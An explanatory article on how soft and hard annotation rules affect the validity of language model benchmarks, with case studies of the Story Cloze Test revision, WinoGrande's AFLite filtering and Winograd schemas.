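# How annotation guidelines shape language model benchmarks: soft and hard rules for writing test items

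## Soft rules, hard rules and what they protect in a test item

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items with known answers. Researchers count how many items a model answers correctly, and readers take the score as a measure of some ability, such as reading comprehension or common sense. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 43.3% included new items written by hand, slightly more than the share that reused data from older benchmarks. Language models generated items for 31.2%.

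The people who write test items are often students, or crowdworkers hired online for small paid tasks. They work from annotation guidelines, written instructions that describe the task and list what to do and avoid. The guidelines might tell them to keep the answer options about equally long, or to leave out anything only an electrician would know. How much such a rule changes the finished benchmark depends a good deal on what happens when a writer ignores it.

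### The parts of an item

An item has a stem that poses the question, a set of answer options, and an answer key that records the right option. The wrong options are called distractors. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses q for the stem, C for the set of choices, and a for the right answer, so the distractors are all the members of C except a.

The smallest multiple-choice item has two options. *PIQA* (2019), a benchmark of physical common sense, pairs a practical goal with two possible solutions, and *Global PIQA* (2025) extended the format to more than a hundred languages. A made-up item of this kind might have the stem "To stop a door hinge from squeaking", the correct option "rub the hinge pin with candle wax" and the incorrect option "rub the hinge pin with wet sand".

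Difficulty is easier to measure than validity, since anyone can count how many test-takers get an item wrong. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's makers want to measure, and counting wrong answers can't establish it. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) borrows from educational testing the idea that every item should produce evidence of the target ability, and that designers should explain how it does so. One of its examples of failure comes from a benchmark of harmful stereotypes, which includes the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. The statement is true, so a model's preference for it provides very little evidence about stereotyping.

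An item can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. If graphite powder replaced the wet sand in the hinge item, many more test-takers would miss it, because graphite also works and the key would list a good answer as wrong. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), called this general problem construct-irrelevant difficulty, where the "construct" is the ability under test. His example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers fail it. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant easiness, in which stray clues let people answer correctly without the ability.

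Both faults turn up in language model benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score lower on items with several writing errors. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each item's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers, to 11 benchmarks. Many items had unusually high guessing rates. Many in the scientific benchmarks had low "feasibility", roughly meaning that even strong models could not reliably answer them correctly, which the paper attributes to flawed question design. So if scores drop after guidelines change, the new rule may have removed a giveaway or pushed writers into ambiguity, and someone has to look at the items to find out which.

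### Three common rules and what they guard against

Matching the lengths of answer options guards against guessing by length. A writer who wants the right answer to be beyond dispute tends to add qualifications, which make it longer. Distractors don't need these qualifications, so over a few dozen items, picking the longer option becomes a decent strategy. An unintended pattern that gives away the answer, like this one, is called an artifact. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025), a survey of benchmark flaws, describes a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models could partly solve the task without seeing the first sentence, by relying on word patterns and sentence lengths. Educators had met the problem long before, and a 19-rule rubric for exam writers includes a rule that options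 be of equal length.

Shared vocabulary between the options makes it harder to guess by word association. Suppose the distractor in the hinge item were "boil the rice for ten minutes". A system that had only learned which words tend to occur together would choose the option containing "hinge", without knowing what wax does to metal. When both options begin with "rub the hinge pin with", the system has to choose between candle wax and wet sand. The rule reduces the word-association cue but may not remove it, since "wax" could occur near "squeaking" more often than "sand" does in ordinary text.

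The ban on specialist knowledge is meant to keep items from being difficult for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. If a common-sense item depends on the trade name of a lubricant, a wrong answer may show only that the test-taker doesn't know the name. Bean and colleagues note that reasoning and prior knowledge are hard to separate in common-sense tests, and they advise testing the knowledge on its own and adjusting the scores. *PIQA* takes its prompts from a website of do-it-yourself instructions, partly because the projects there are unusual but use tools and materials familiar to most people.

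Whether this last rule makes sense depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark of graduate-level science tests expertise, so a ban on requiring it would defeat the benchmark's purpose. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but essential to a test of broader mathematical power.

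Length matching and shared vocabulary lower guessers' scores, whereas the knowledge rule raises the scores of test-takers who have the target ability but don't know the trade. Scores on a benchmark that adopts all of these rules could therefore rise or fall.

### What makes a rule hard

A soft rule is a guideline left to the writer's judgement, with no check that rejects items breaking it. A hard rule is enforced by a check, a filter or the task format, so items that break it are removed or never get written. The difference lies in enforcement, not wording. "Options must have the same length" is a soft rule if nobody measures the options, while "Please try to keep the options alike" is a hard rule if a script sends back every item whose options differ by more than two words.

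There are several steps between asking writers to follow a rule and using a format that makes breaking it impossible. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024), the fullest survey of the subject, covers most of them and gives the number of papers with human annotators that report each one.

| Step | What happens to an item that breaks the rule | Soft or hard | Papers reporting it (Klie and colleagues) |
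|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the guidelines | Nothing | Soft | 60% describe the scheme, show the interface or publish guidelines |
| Good and bad examples | Nothing | Soft | No count |
| Training or a qualification test | Nothing, though weak writers may never start | Soft | 18% each |
| Bonus pay | The writer may lose money and the item may stay | Soft | 4% |
| Validation by other people | Rejection or repair, if they look for that breach | Hard for whatever they check | 41% |
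| Automatic filter | Rejection or repair | Hard | 11% report automatic checks |
| Task format | Nobody can write it | Hard | No count |

A qualification test is a strict check on writers, but it doesn't cover the items they write after passing. Training may well help. Klie and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that associated more intensive training with higher agreement between annotators. They are less encouraging about the common practice of admitting only crowdworkers with a high approval rate, which earlier work had not clearly linked to quality. They also warn that bonuses may lead people to meet the target at the expense of the work. They add that few studies have measured how any of these methods affects quality, so the order of the steps reflects how strongly each is enforced, not how well it works.

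A benchmark can have plenty of validation and still leave most of its rules soft. Often, a second person answers each item without seeing the key, and the organisers review or drop the item if that answer doesn't match the key. This catches wrong keys and the graphite problem. But an item whose right answer is three times as long as its distractor still passes, and may pass more easily than a good one.

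An automatic filter can count words and measure overlap between options, but it is much harder to automate a judgment about whether an ordinary adult would know something. Klie and colleagues recommend that people review the output of any automatic check so that it does not introduce new errors. Fixed formats are stricter than filters but cover less. A template that prints one sentence with a single blank, and lets the writer supply only the two words that could fill it, forces every writer to use shared vocabulary but does not affect whether the words are fair.

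Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, combined several of these steps. Nine undergraduates wrote open-ended questions about Portuguese culture with short answers, and the final set has 327 questions. Nearly every guideline came with a good and a bad example. Under the rule on knowledge level, anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer. The good example for this rule asks who the country's first king was, and the bad one asks who founded a newspaper. The students did a trial round, discussed the results and met regularly afterwards. A separate team then checked the proposed questions against the guidelines, and many of the bad examples in the paper are proposals that this team rejected.

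Most of the guidelines are worded with "should", but the rules were hard. Under one that begins with "Ideally", ChatGPT and similar models should get the question wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash later answered about 36% of the finished questions correctly, so this rule cannot have worked as a strict filter against that model.

The literature uses all these words loosely. Branco and colleagues put sentences with "should" under the heading of constraints. Klie and colleagues call everyone an annotator, including people who only write text. They use "validation" to mean the inspection of finished annotations, while Messick uses it for the long process of finding out what a score means. Authors seldom have a separate name for a rule that someone enforces, so readers have to look for the check to find out whether a rule is enforced.

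### The options-only test

An options-only test checks whether the options leak the answer by hiding the stem and having a model choose from the options alone. Blind guessing gets half of two-option items right and a quarter of four-option items. A score reliably above that level shows that the options carry information about the answer.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models 1,000 items from each of three popular benchmarks with the questions removed, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

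The three researchers argue against concluding that more than half of ARC is broken. They read 180 written reasoning traces from models working on ARC without the questions. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then got the item right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the item wrong. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it has used much of the knowledge the item was meant to test. The researchers concede that the traces are only soft evidence, since a written trace need not show what produced the answer, but the pattern is hard to explain by shallow cues alone. The *BenchMarker* toolkit applies this distinction by flagging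 an item only if models pick the right option without the stem and also fail to reconstruct the question.

One of their items shows how a rule can stop a model from guessing the answer from the options alone. The stem asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, as the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. Guidelines for exam writers advise making options similar in content. After the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This is one example, and nobody has shown that the same edit would work across a whole benchmark.

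A chance-level result on an options-only test has limits too. In the hinge item with the rice distractor, nothing in "rub the hinge pin with candle wax" or "boil the rice for ten minutes" marks either option as correct, so the test finds no problem. But when the stem is visible, the word "hinge" gives the answer away. The test is therefore good for checking length matching but poor at detecting associations between stem and options.

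### What a leftover cue is worth

For items with two options, a little arithmetic shows how much a broken rule can matter. Let v be the share of items that break the rule, and let q be the probability that the resulting cue points to the right answer. Imagine a guesser who understands nothing, follows the cue where there is one, and tosses a coin everywhere else. The expected score is

(1 − v) × 0.5 + v × q.

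Suppose 30% of the items break the length rule, and the longer option is right in 90% of those. A guesser who favors the longer option scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62%, instead of the 50% expected from chance.

The same formula can be written as 0.5 + v × (q − 0.5), which shows two ways to counter a cue. One is stricter enforcement, which lowers v. If v falls from 30% of items to 5%, the guesser's score drops to 52%. The other is to leave the lengths alone and bring q to one half, by making sure that the longer option is wrong as often as it is right. The guesser then gains nothing from the cue, however large v is. Pushing q well below one half does not help, because a model that has seen enough of the items can learn to pick the shorter option.

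The gain is smaller for real models because they know some of the answers. A model that knows the answer to half the items and picks randomly between two options on the rest would score 75%. If it uses the cue on the rest instead, and the cue is spread evenly over the items, it would score 81%. Those six points are easily enough to reorder a ranking of models if some of them exploit the cue and others do not.

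Small leaks are also hard to detect. On 100 two-option items, chance moves a guesser's score by about five points up or down, so the 62% would stand out but the 54% that follows from v = 0.1 would not. With 1,000 items, the noise falls to about 1.6 points and the smaller leak becomes visible too. Statistical tests that compare the finished items with the written rule also need many items to detect small differences.

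### How often dataset papers show their rules

Outsiders often cannot find out what the writers were told and who checked it, although everything above assumes they can. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers introducing text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and rated about 30% of those with human annotators as subpar in quality management. Most of these papers described the annotation process briefly or not at all. The 60% in the table is generous because it includes papers that only described their labelling scheme or printed a picture of the interface. One researcher assigned all the ratings, and the sample leans towards popular datasets, which Klie and colleagues expect to be better than average.

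*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger count, found worse reporting. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language processing venues. The papers released guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks, reported annotator training for 18.7%, and gave some account of how annotators were recruited for 90.4%. On a hand-checked sample, the model's labels matched the final labels about as well as the human readers' labels matched each other, although guideline availability was among the categories on which those readers differed most. Reporting has improved since 2018, but there was no clear jump after the conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, and progress has been slower since then.

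Narrower surveys had similar findings. For *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues looked at 39 papers presenting multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control, in several cases because the authors had taken items from human exams and assumed they were sound. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that about half had missing or unclear quality procedures. Only ten of the dataset teams explicitly said they had refined their guidelines after discussion. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) had somewhat more encouraging results. It found guidelines and quality checks in a growing share of dataset papers at several conferences between 2022 and 2024.

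When a paper doesn't mention any checks, the team may well have run a pilot or a length filter and thought it too routine to report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat missing details as a gap in transparency. The omission still leaves a reader who is trying to interpret a score in much the same position as if nobody had checked. A published guideline shows what the writers were asked to do. To tell from the paper whether a rule was hard or soft, the reader also needs an account of the checks, preferably with a count of the items they removed.

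## Story Cloze Test: a length limit and a rewritten task

The Story Cloze Test, released in 2016, checks whether a system can tell a fitting ending to a short story from one that doesn't fit. Within a year, other researchers showed that a system could pick many of the right endings without reading the stories. A 2018 revision tried two new sets of instructions for writers, both of which limited how much the endings could differ in length. Scores from before and after such a revision are rare, which makes these valuable, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

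### Four sentences and two endings

The Story Cloze Test comes from *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016). The researchers first paid crowdworkers to write roughly 50,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. For the test, they took 13,500 of the stories, removed the last sentence of each and showed the other four to a new worker, who wrote a right and a wrong ending for ten cents a pair. In one item, Karen goes to a concert with her new college roommate and has a wonderful time. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate". A system reads the four sentences and picks one of the two endings.

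The instructions required each ending to include a character from the story and to be realistic and sensible when read by itself. The second requirement was meant to exclude endings that would be odd in any story, such as someone being angry about winning. Because one worker wrote both endings, a difference between two people's styles could not reveal the answer.

Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write. The researchers attached each ending to its story and asked three other workers whether the five sentences made sense together. They kept an item only if all three accepted the story with the right ending and marked down the story with the wrong one. Of the 13,500 items, 3,742 (28%) passed, and humans score 100% on the test because the filter removed every item people disagreed about. Coherence was therefore a hard rule, but the condition that an ending make sense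 by itself was soft, since the raters judged only whole stories. The paper mentions no rule about making the two endings alike in length or wording.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues looked for shortcuts. Their best baseline system scored 58.5%. Another baseline, an early options-only test, chose the ending whose main event got more search engine hits and scored 52.0%, barely above chance. They took the low scores as evidence that shallow methods would not work. But the search engine baseline could detect only one kind of leak, an ending that describes an unlikely event, and the actual leak was of a different kind.

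### What the style of an ending gave away

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on labelled endings from the validation items, without the stories. It used the number of words in an ending, sequences of up to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech, so that these features would reflect style more than topic. On the test items, the classifier labelled single endings correctly 64.5% of the time. Given both endings of an item, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, about 14 points better than the best 2016 baseline, which used the stories. With 1,871 test items, chance moves a score by only a little over one point.

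Each cue was small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words, compared with 8.47 for wrong endings. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun, and they used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and used "and" more often.

Since the same worker wrote both endings, personal style can't explain the pattern. Schwartz and colleagues argue that the task itself changed how people wrote, citing research on lying that found similar traits, such as fewer pronouns. They suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind, but say this needs more study. Some of the cues may appear simply because the quickest way to write a wrong ending is to reverse a feeling or deny an event, which brings in negative words whatever the writer's state of mind.

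They also saw a hint that soft rules might help. COPA, an older common-sense benchmark, had asked its writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the same kind of classifier scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA is much smaller, which they concede may explain part of the low score, and its writers had a different task.

### Two ways to write a wrong ending

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (2018), Sharma, Allen and colleagues, including Mostafazadeh, set out to replace the endings. They collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting a wrong ending for each.

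Method 1 kept the 2016 task, in which a worker saw the first four sentences of a story and wrote both endings. It added three requests: the endings should stay within the story's subject area, differ in length by no more than two words, and, "when possible", have a similar tone.

Method 2 changed the task so that a worker saw the complete story and edited its last sentence until the story stopped making sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original's length, and the change could not be as simple as putting "not" in front of a verb or a description. The original sentence served as the right ending.

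To measure the remaining cues, the researchers built EndingReg, an endings-only classifier much like the one from 2017. They also ran *cogcomp*, the leading system on the 2016 test, which scores an ending by how well it fits the story's events, feelings and topic. Another system in the comparison, *word2vec*, picks the ending whose words are closest in meaning to the story's.

| System | 2016 test | Method 1 pilot (free writing) | Method 2 pilot (editing) | 2018 test |
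|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndingReg, endings only | 71.5% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 64.4% |
| *cogcomp* | 77.6% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| *word2vec* | 53.9% | not reported | not reported | 59.4% |

According to the team's conference slides, *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (2018), editing did slightly better, and the team used it for the final set. A check by three workers, like the one in 2016, left 1,571 items for validation and another 1,571 for testing.

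### Length was easy to count and worth little

Before writing the new instructions, Sharma and colleagues tested which features of the old endings predicted the correct answer. EndingReg scored 50.3%, no better than chance, using length, sentiment and sentence complexity together. It scored 69.7% using word sequences alone and 71.5% using all the features combined. The word limit was the only request in Method 1 that a script could check without judgement, but it addressed a cue with almost no predictive value.

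The difference in length was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but only about a quarter of a word. With thousands of endings, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to help a guesser much. If the test covered all 3,742 items and lengths roughly followed a bell curve, someone who always chose the longer ending would be right about 53% of the time.

The same calculation suggests that sentiment predicted the right ending better than the 50.3% implies. One of the two sentiment tools rated right endings as clearly more positive, and always choosing the more positive ending should have scored around 60%. The slides describe the 50.3% as the lowest result of ten runs, which may explain some of the gap. So the request for a similar tone may have addressed a stronger cue than the word limit did, but it was also the vaguest of the three and the hardest to check.

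A two-word limit has another weakness even when every writer obeys it, because it restricts how much the two endings differ in length but not which one is longer. If the right ending were one word longer in every item, the whole set would comply, and a guesser who always picked the longer ending would score 100%.

A rule for the word sequences was harder to write. Wrong endings contained more negations, as also happens in natural language inference datasets, and the ban on simply inserting "not" was meant to prevent this. Other cues would have been hard to foresee. For instance, "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because it came to mind quickly when writers needed a wrong object.

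### Why the two methods don't isolate enforcement

On the published evidence, the word limits in Method 1 and Method 2 were both soft. Sharma and colleagues give them only as instructions in the prompt. They do not say whether the interface counted words or blocked endings that were too long, and they mention no later script that measured the endings. The three workers who checked the items judged whether the stories made sense. Nobody has reported how many writers kept to the limits.

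Even if both forms had a word counter, comparing the methods would mix the effects of several changes. In Method 1 one person wrote two new sentences, while in Method 2 the story's author wrote the right ending and someone edited it to make the wrong one. The limit was two words in Method 1 and three in Method 2. Only Method 1 asked for a similar tone, and only Method 2 banned the easy negation. Isolating the effect of enforcement would take at least four groups of writers, covering free writing and editing, each with and without a length check.

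The gap between the pilots is also small. EndingReg scored 1.4 points lower on the edited endings, and *cogcomp*'s scores differed by less than a point. The paper doesn't give the size of either pilot set. If each had contained all 5,000 stories, a gap of at least 1.4 points would occur by chance about one time in eight, and more often if the sets were smaller.

Comparing Method 1 with the original test may be more informative, because the writing task was the same and the main change was the added requests. EndingReg's score fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%. The stories and probably the workers were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that asking people to mind length, subject and tone removed the cues.

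Editing should still help, because an edited ending keeps much of the wording of a sentence that somebody wrote in earnest, which leaves the worker less room to fall into the style of a wrong ending. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier had separated original last sentences from newly written wrong ones 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for right and wrong endings by the same worker. Pairing a story's real ending with a wrong one written from scratch would therefore probably have made the leak worse, and editing avoids that. In the 2018 set, right and wrong endings differed about half as much as before in how often they used particular word and character sequences.

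### What remained after the revision

EndingReg's largest drop, from 69.5% to 64.4%, came between the editing pilot and the finished test, although the basic method seems to have stayed the same. The final check may have removed some of the most obvious items. The training data may also have mattered, since the paper doesn't say whether EndingReg was trained on old or new items before the 2018 test. A classifier trained only on the old endings could score poorly on the new ones because the cues had changed, even if the new cues were just as strong. The slides give EndingReg's score on the 2018 test as 55.8%, without explaining the difference.

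The fall in *cogcomp*'s score raises the same problem. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the biases of the old endings and did not really understand the stories. But it had already lost almost 13 points on the Method 1 pilot, where EndingReg lost less than one, so style cues were evidently still there to exploit. *cogcomp* may have been relying on old cues that no longer indicated the right ending, or the new stories may have suited it less well.

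Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) provide clearer evidence in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, using a system built on BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They trained the system separately for each version of the test, on that version's own validation items. Given only the endings, it scored 80.6% on the 2016 test and 69.1% on the 2018 test. A system would get these scores if the endings settled the answer in 61% of the old items and 38% of the new ones, and it guessed on the rest. The revision therefore removed a good part of the leak, but the stronger model used much more of what remained than EndingReg had.

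With the stories included, the same system scored 90.1% and 82.0%. Most of each story hardly affected its score. Leaving out any one of the first three sentences changed the 2018 score by at most 0.2 points, while leaving out the fourth lowered it by seven. Shuffling the four sentences lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with 0.8 on the old test. The new items depended a little more on the order of events, but still only weakly for a test of story understanding, and rules about the wording of endings were unlikely to fix that.

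The revision may even have added a cue. The score of *word2vec*, which only compares the story's words with those of each ending, rose from 53.9% to 59.4%, almost level with *cogcomp*. The right ending was now the story author's own sentence, and some edits may have moved the wrong ending off topic. An options-only test would not detect such a cue, because it leaves out the story.

The new test did change how far apart the systems were. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 86.5% on the old test and about 81% on the new one, according to Sharma and colleagues' slides. Its lead over *cogcomp* grew from 9 points to 20, because the old endings had made *cogcomp* look much closer to GPT than it was.

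### The test today

Later models have surpassed all of these scores. *XStoryCloze* extends the 2016 test to 11 languages, and *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores on the English items of 99.6% for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 96.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scores that high can't show how much a model relies on the story and how much on cues in the endings. The 2016 items are public, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

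The 2018 revision never fully replaced the original. In August 2026 the project's page at the University of Rochester, *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora*, still offered the 2016 items and carried a notice to look out for new test sets. Researchers now use the test mostly for smaller or more specialised models. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used *XStoryCloze* to study two small open models. They left out the even smaller GPT-2 partly because it scored near chance on their benchmarks.

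Some later designs avoid asking anyone to write a wrong ending. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, uses two spoken versions of the test. One keeps the human-written wrong endings. The other takes the right ending of a different story as the distractor, so both options come from people who were trying to write a good ending. However, a model can often succeed on this version just by detecting a change of topic.

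*Possible Stories* (2022) goes further by making every option a possible ending to the same story. Several crowdworkers write the endings, and each question adds a condition that makes one of them the most likely. The same ending can be right for one question and wrong for another, so its style can't reliably show that it is the answer.

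## WinoGrande and Balanced COPA: pairing items so that wording gives less away

Rewriting the endings of the Story Cloze Test removed some cues but left others that nobody had thought to ban. Writing items in pairs can counter even cues that nobody knows about. Both items in a pair offer the same two options, but a different option is right in each, so anything that makes an option look right by itself helps a guesser on one item and hurts on the other. Two benchmarks from 2019 use such pairs. For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote tens of thousands of pairs, many of which an automatic filter then broke up. Balanced COPA adds a partner for every item in one half of an older benchmark, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives.

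### The trophy and the suitcase

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed sentence pairs like this in 2010 as a test of whether a machine understands language. He named them Winograd schemas after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis.

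*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) lists the conditions that a schema has to meet. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun, which refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence. Both sentences must sound natural and be easy to understand. Two more conditions exclude shortcuts. The first rules out pairing "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" with a version that ends in "carcinogenic", because only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. The second rules out a sentence in which a race car zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "race car" and "fast" tend to appear together in text.

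The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Any cue outside the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. For example, someone who always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun can expect to be right half the time. Pairing therefore sets q, the probability that a leftover cue points to the right answer, to exactly one half, even if nobody knows what the cue is. An options-only test on complete pairs must give 50% accuracy, because both sentences have the same options, "trophy" and "suitcase".

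Pairing doesn't stop the changed word from giving away the answer. A system that knows only which words tend to occur together would match "fast" with the race car and "slow" with the bus, and get both sentences right. Only the ban on word association guards against this, and it was a soft rule that the writers applied by their own judgement. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection (13.6%) break it. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" now has to be "removed" or "repaired". The word "repaired" suggests the roof, because people often repair roofs and hardly ever repair trees.

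The conditions also made schemas slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour, and the collection never reached 300 sentences. One discarded idea was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish". It failed because "foolish mistake" is much more common than "foolish book".

### WinoGrande's rules and its human check

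By 2019, language models were scoring about 90% on versions of the Winograd test. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that cues explained part of this score and set out to build a larger, harder test. They paid crowdworkers 40 cents a pair to write "twins", the two sentences of a schema.

Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Workers were told to avoid word association. Each pair had to be about either two people of the same gender or two physical objects. It also had to contain an "anchor word", which the worker picked from a randomly assigned article on the how-to website WikiHow. In pilots, anchor words made the topics far more varied.

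The overlap rule is looser than Levesque's condition. In a 20-word sentence, a 70% overlap lets six words differ, and each extra changed word is another possible cue that pairing doesn't cancel. The paper gives the limits on length and overlap only as instructions. A script could check both, but the paper doesn't say whether the form rejected pairs that broke them.

The ban on word association, which no script of that kind could enforce, did get a check. The workers had written 77,000 questions, each consisting of one twin and its two options, and three other workers judged every question. It had to pass three conditions:

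- Most of the three chose the right option.
- They agreed that one option was clearly more plausible than the other.
- They judged that word association with the text next to the pronoun was not enough to answer it.

About 53,000 questions (68%) passed. By the end of this step, the association rule was a hard rule, but applying it depended on three people's judgment of which words go together.

### How AFLite works

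People who judge one question at a time can't notice a pattern that only shows up across thousands. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that such patterns arise because writers unknowingly reuse the same few strategies. They devised AFLite to find these patterns. It is a form of adversarial filtering, which removes items that a chosen model answers correctly.

The researchers first trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and dropped those questions from the data. With the trained model they converted each of the other 47,000 or so into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the question inside the model. AFLite then works on the embeddings alone:

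1. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding whether option 1 or option 2 is right. A linear classifier only weights the numbers and adds them up, so it can find only simple patterns.
2. Let the classifier predict the answers to all the questions it did not train on.
3. Repeat this with new random picks until there are 64 classifiers.
4. Score each question by the share of its predictions that were correct.
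5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
6. Start again with what is left. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 questions to delete, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

If 50 classifiers predict the answer to a question and 40 are correct, the question scores 0.8 and becomes a candidate for deletion. At 500 deletions a round, it takes about 70 rounds to get from 47,000 questions to the final 12,282, which are 16% of what the workers wrote. Of these, 1,767 form the test set. An earlier adversarial filter retrained a large model in every round, whereas AFLite computes the embeddings once. It therefore needs little enough compute that *PIQA* used it too.

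To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number and compared the questions whose answer is option 1 with those whose answer is option 2. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering. Deleting questions at random lowered it only to 2.51, so shrinking the dataset did little by itself to reduce the difference between the groups.

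A filter based on single words did little better, at 2.42. It measures how strongly each word is associated with the answer "option 1", adds up these values for each twin, and keeps only the pairs whose sums are close. The words that twins share cancel out, so only the words that differ affect the comparison.

After AFLite, the divergence was 0.12, a large drop. The researchers measured it on embeddings from the same RoBERTa model that had picked the questions to delete, so the drop shows that the filter worked as intended but is weaker evidence about cues that a different model might use.

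The WinoGrande paper also reports scores for BERT and RoBERTa trained on only the words around the blank that replaces the pronoun. The models scored 51.9% and 50.0% on the filtered test, close to chance, so associations with the nearby words no longer helped. The paper gives no such scores for the unfiltered questions, so it is unclear how much of this was due to AFLite and how much to the writers and the human check.

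### What the human rules missed

In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". The second sentence replaces "exciting" with "dull". The pair follows every written rule. Each sentence is 17 words long, and the two differ in only one word. Nothing in "he found them exciting" suggests balls more than blocks, so the pair would also pass the human test for word association.

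The structure gives away the answer. The monkey loves one thing and ignores another, "exciting" is positive and "dull" is negative, so a system can get both twins right by matching positive with positive and negative with negative. In another flagged pair, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" was very weak or very strong. A writer who has found this pattern can produce dozens of such pairs without any single one looking suspicious. Counting words wouldn't reveal the pattern either, since "exciting" can go with the first option in one pair and the second in another.

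AFLite kept a pair of sentences in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other. Neither hour is good or bad in itself, and the reader has to work out that getting up later leaves less time.

Whether the monkey pair is flawed is debatable. People who read it presumably also rely on the common-sense knowledge that we love what excites us. AFLite deletes whatever is easy to predict from RoBERTa's embeddings, whether the prediction relies on a trick or on knowledge.

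A result in a footnote of the WinoGrande paper suggests that AFLite removed sound questions as well as flawed ones. BERT and RoBERTa scored at chance on the filtered test when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions. RoBERTa reached 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 questions drawn at random from the full training set, most of which AFLite had rejected, and 79.1% when trained on all 40,938. Humans scored 94.0%. The rejected questions should not have helped if they taught RoBERTa only tricks that no longer worked on the test. Either many of them were sound, or the test still contained patterns too complicated for a linear classifier to detect.

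### Twins without a partner

AFLite deletes questions individually rather than in pairs, so it often dropped one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the questions in the filtered set have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues did their own count and found 56%.

The guarantee about cues doesn't cover a question without its twin, which is just an ordinary two-option item. A guesser who ignores the changed word must score 50% on complete pairs but could in principle get every unpaired question right. The highest possible score for such a guesser is therefore 67% if a third of the questions are unpaired, and 78% if 56% are. A guesser relying on real cues would score much lower.

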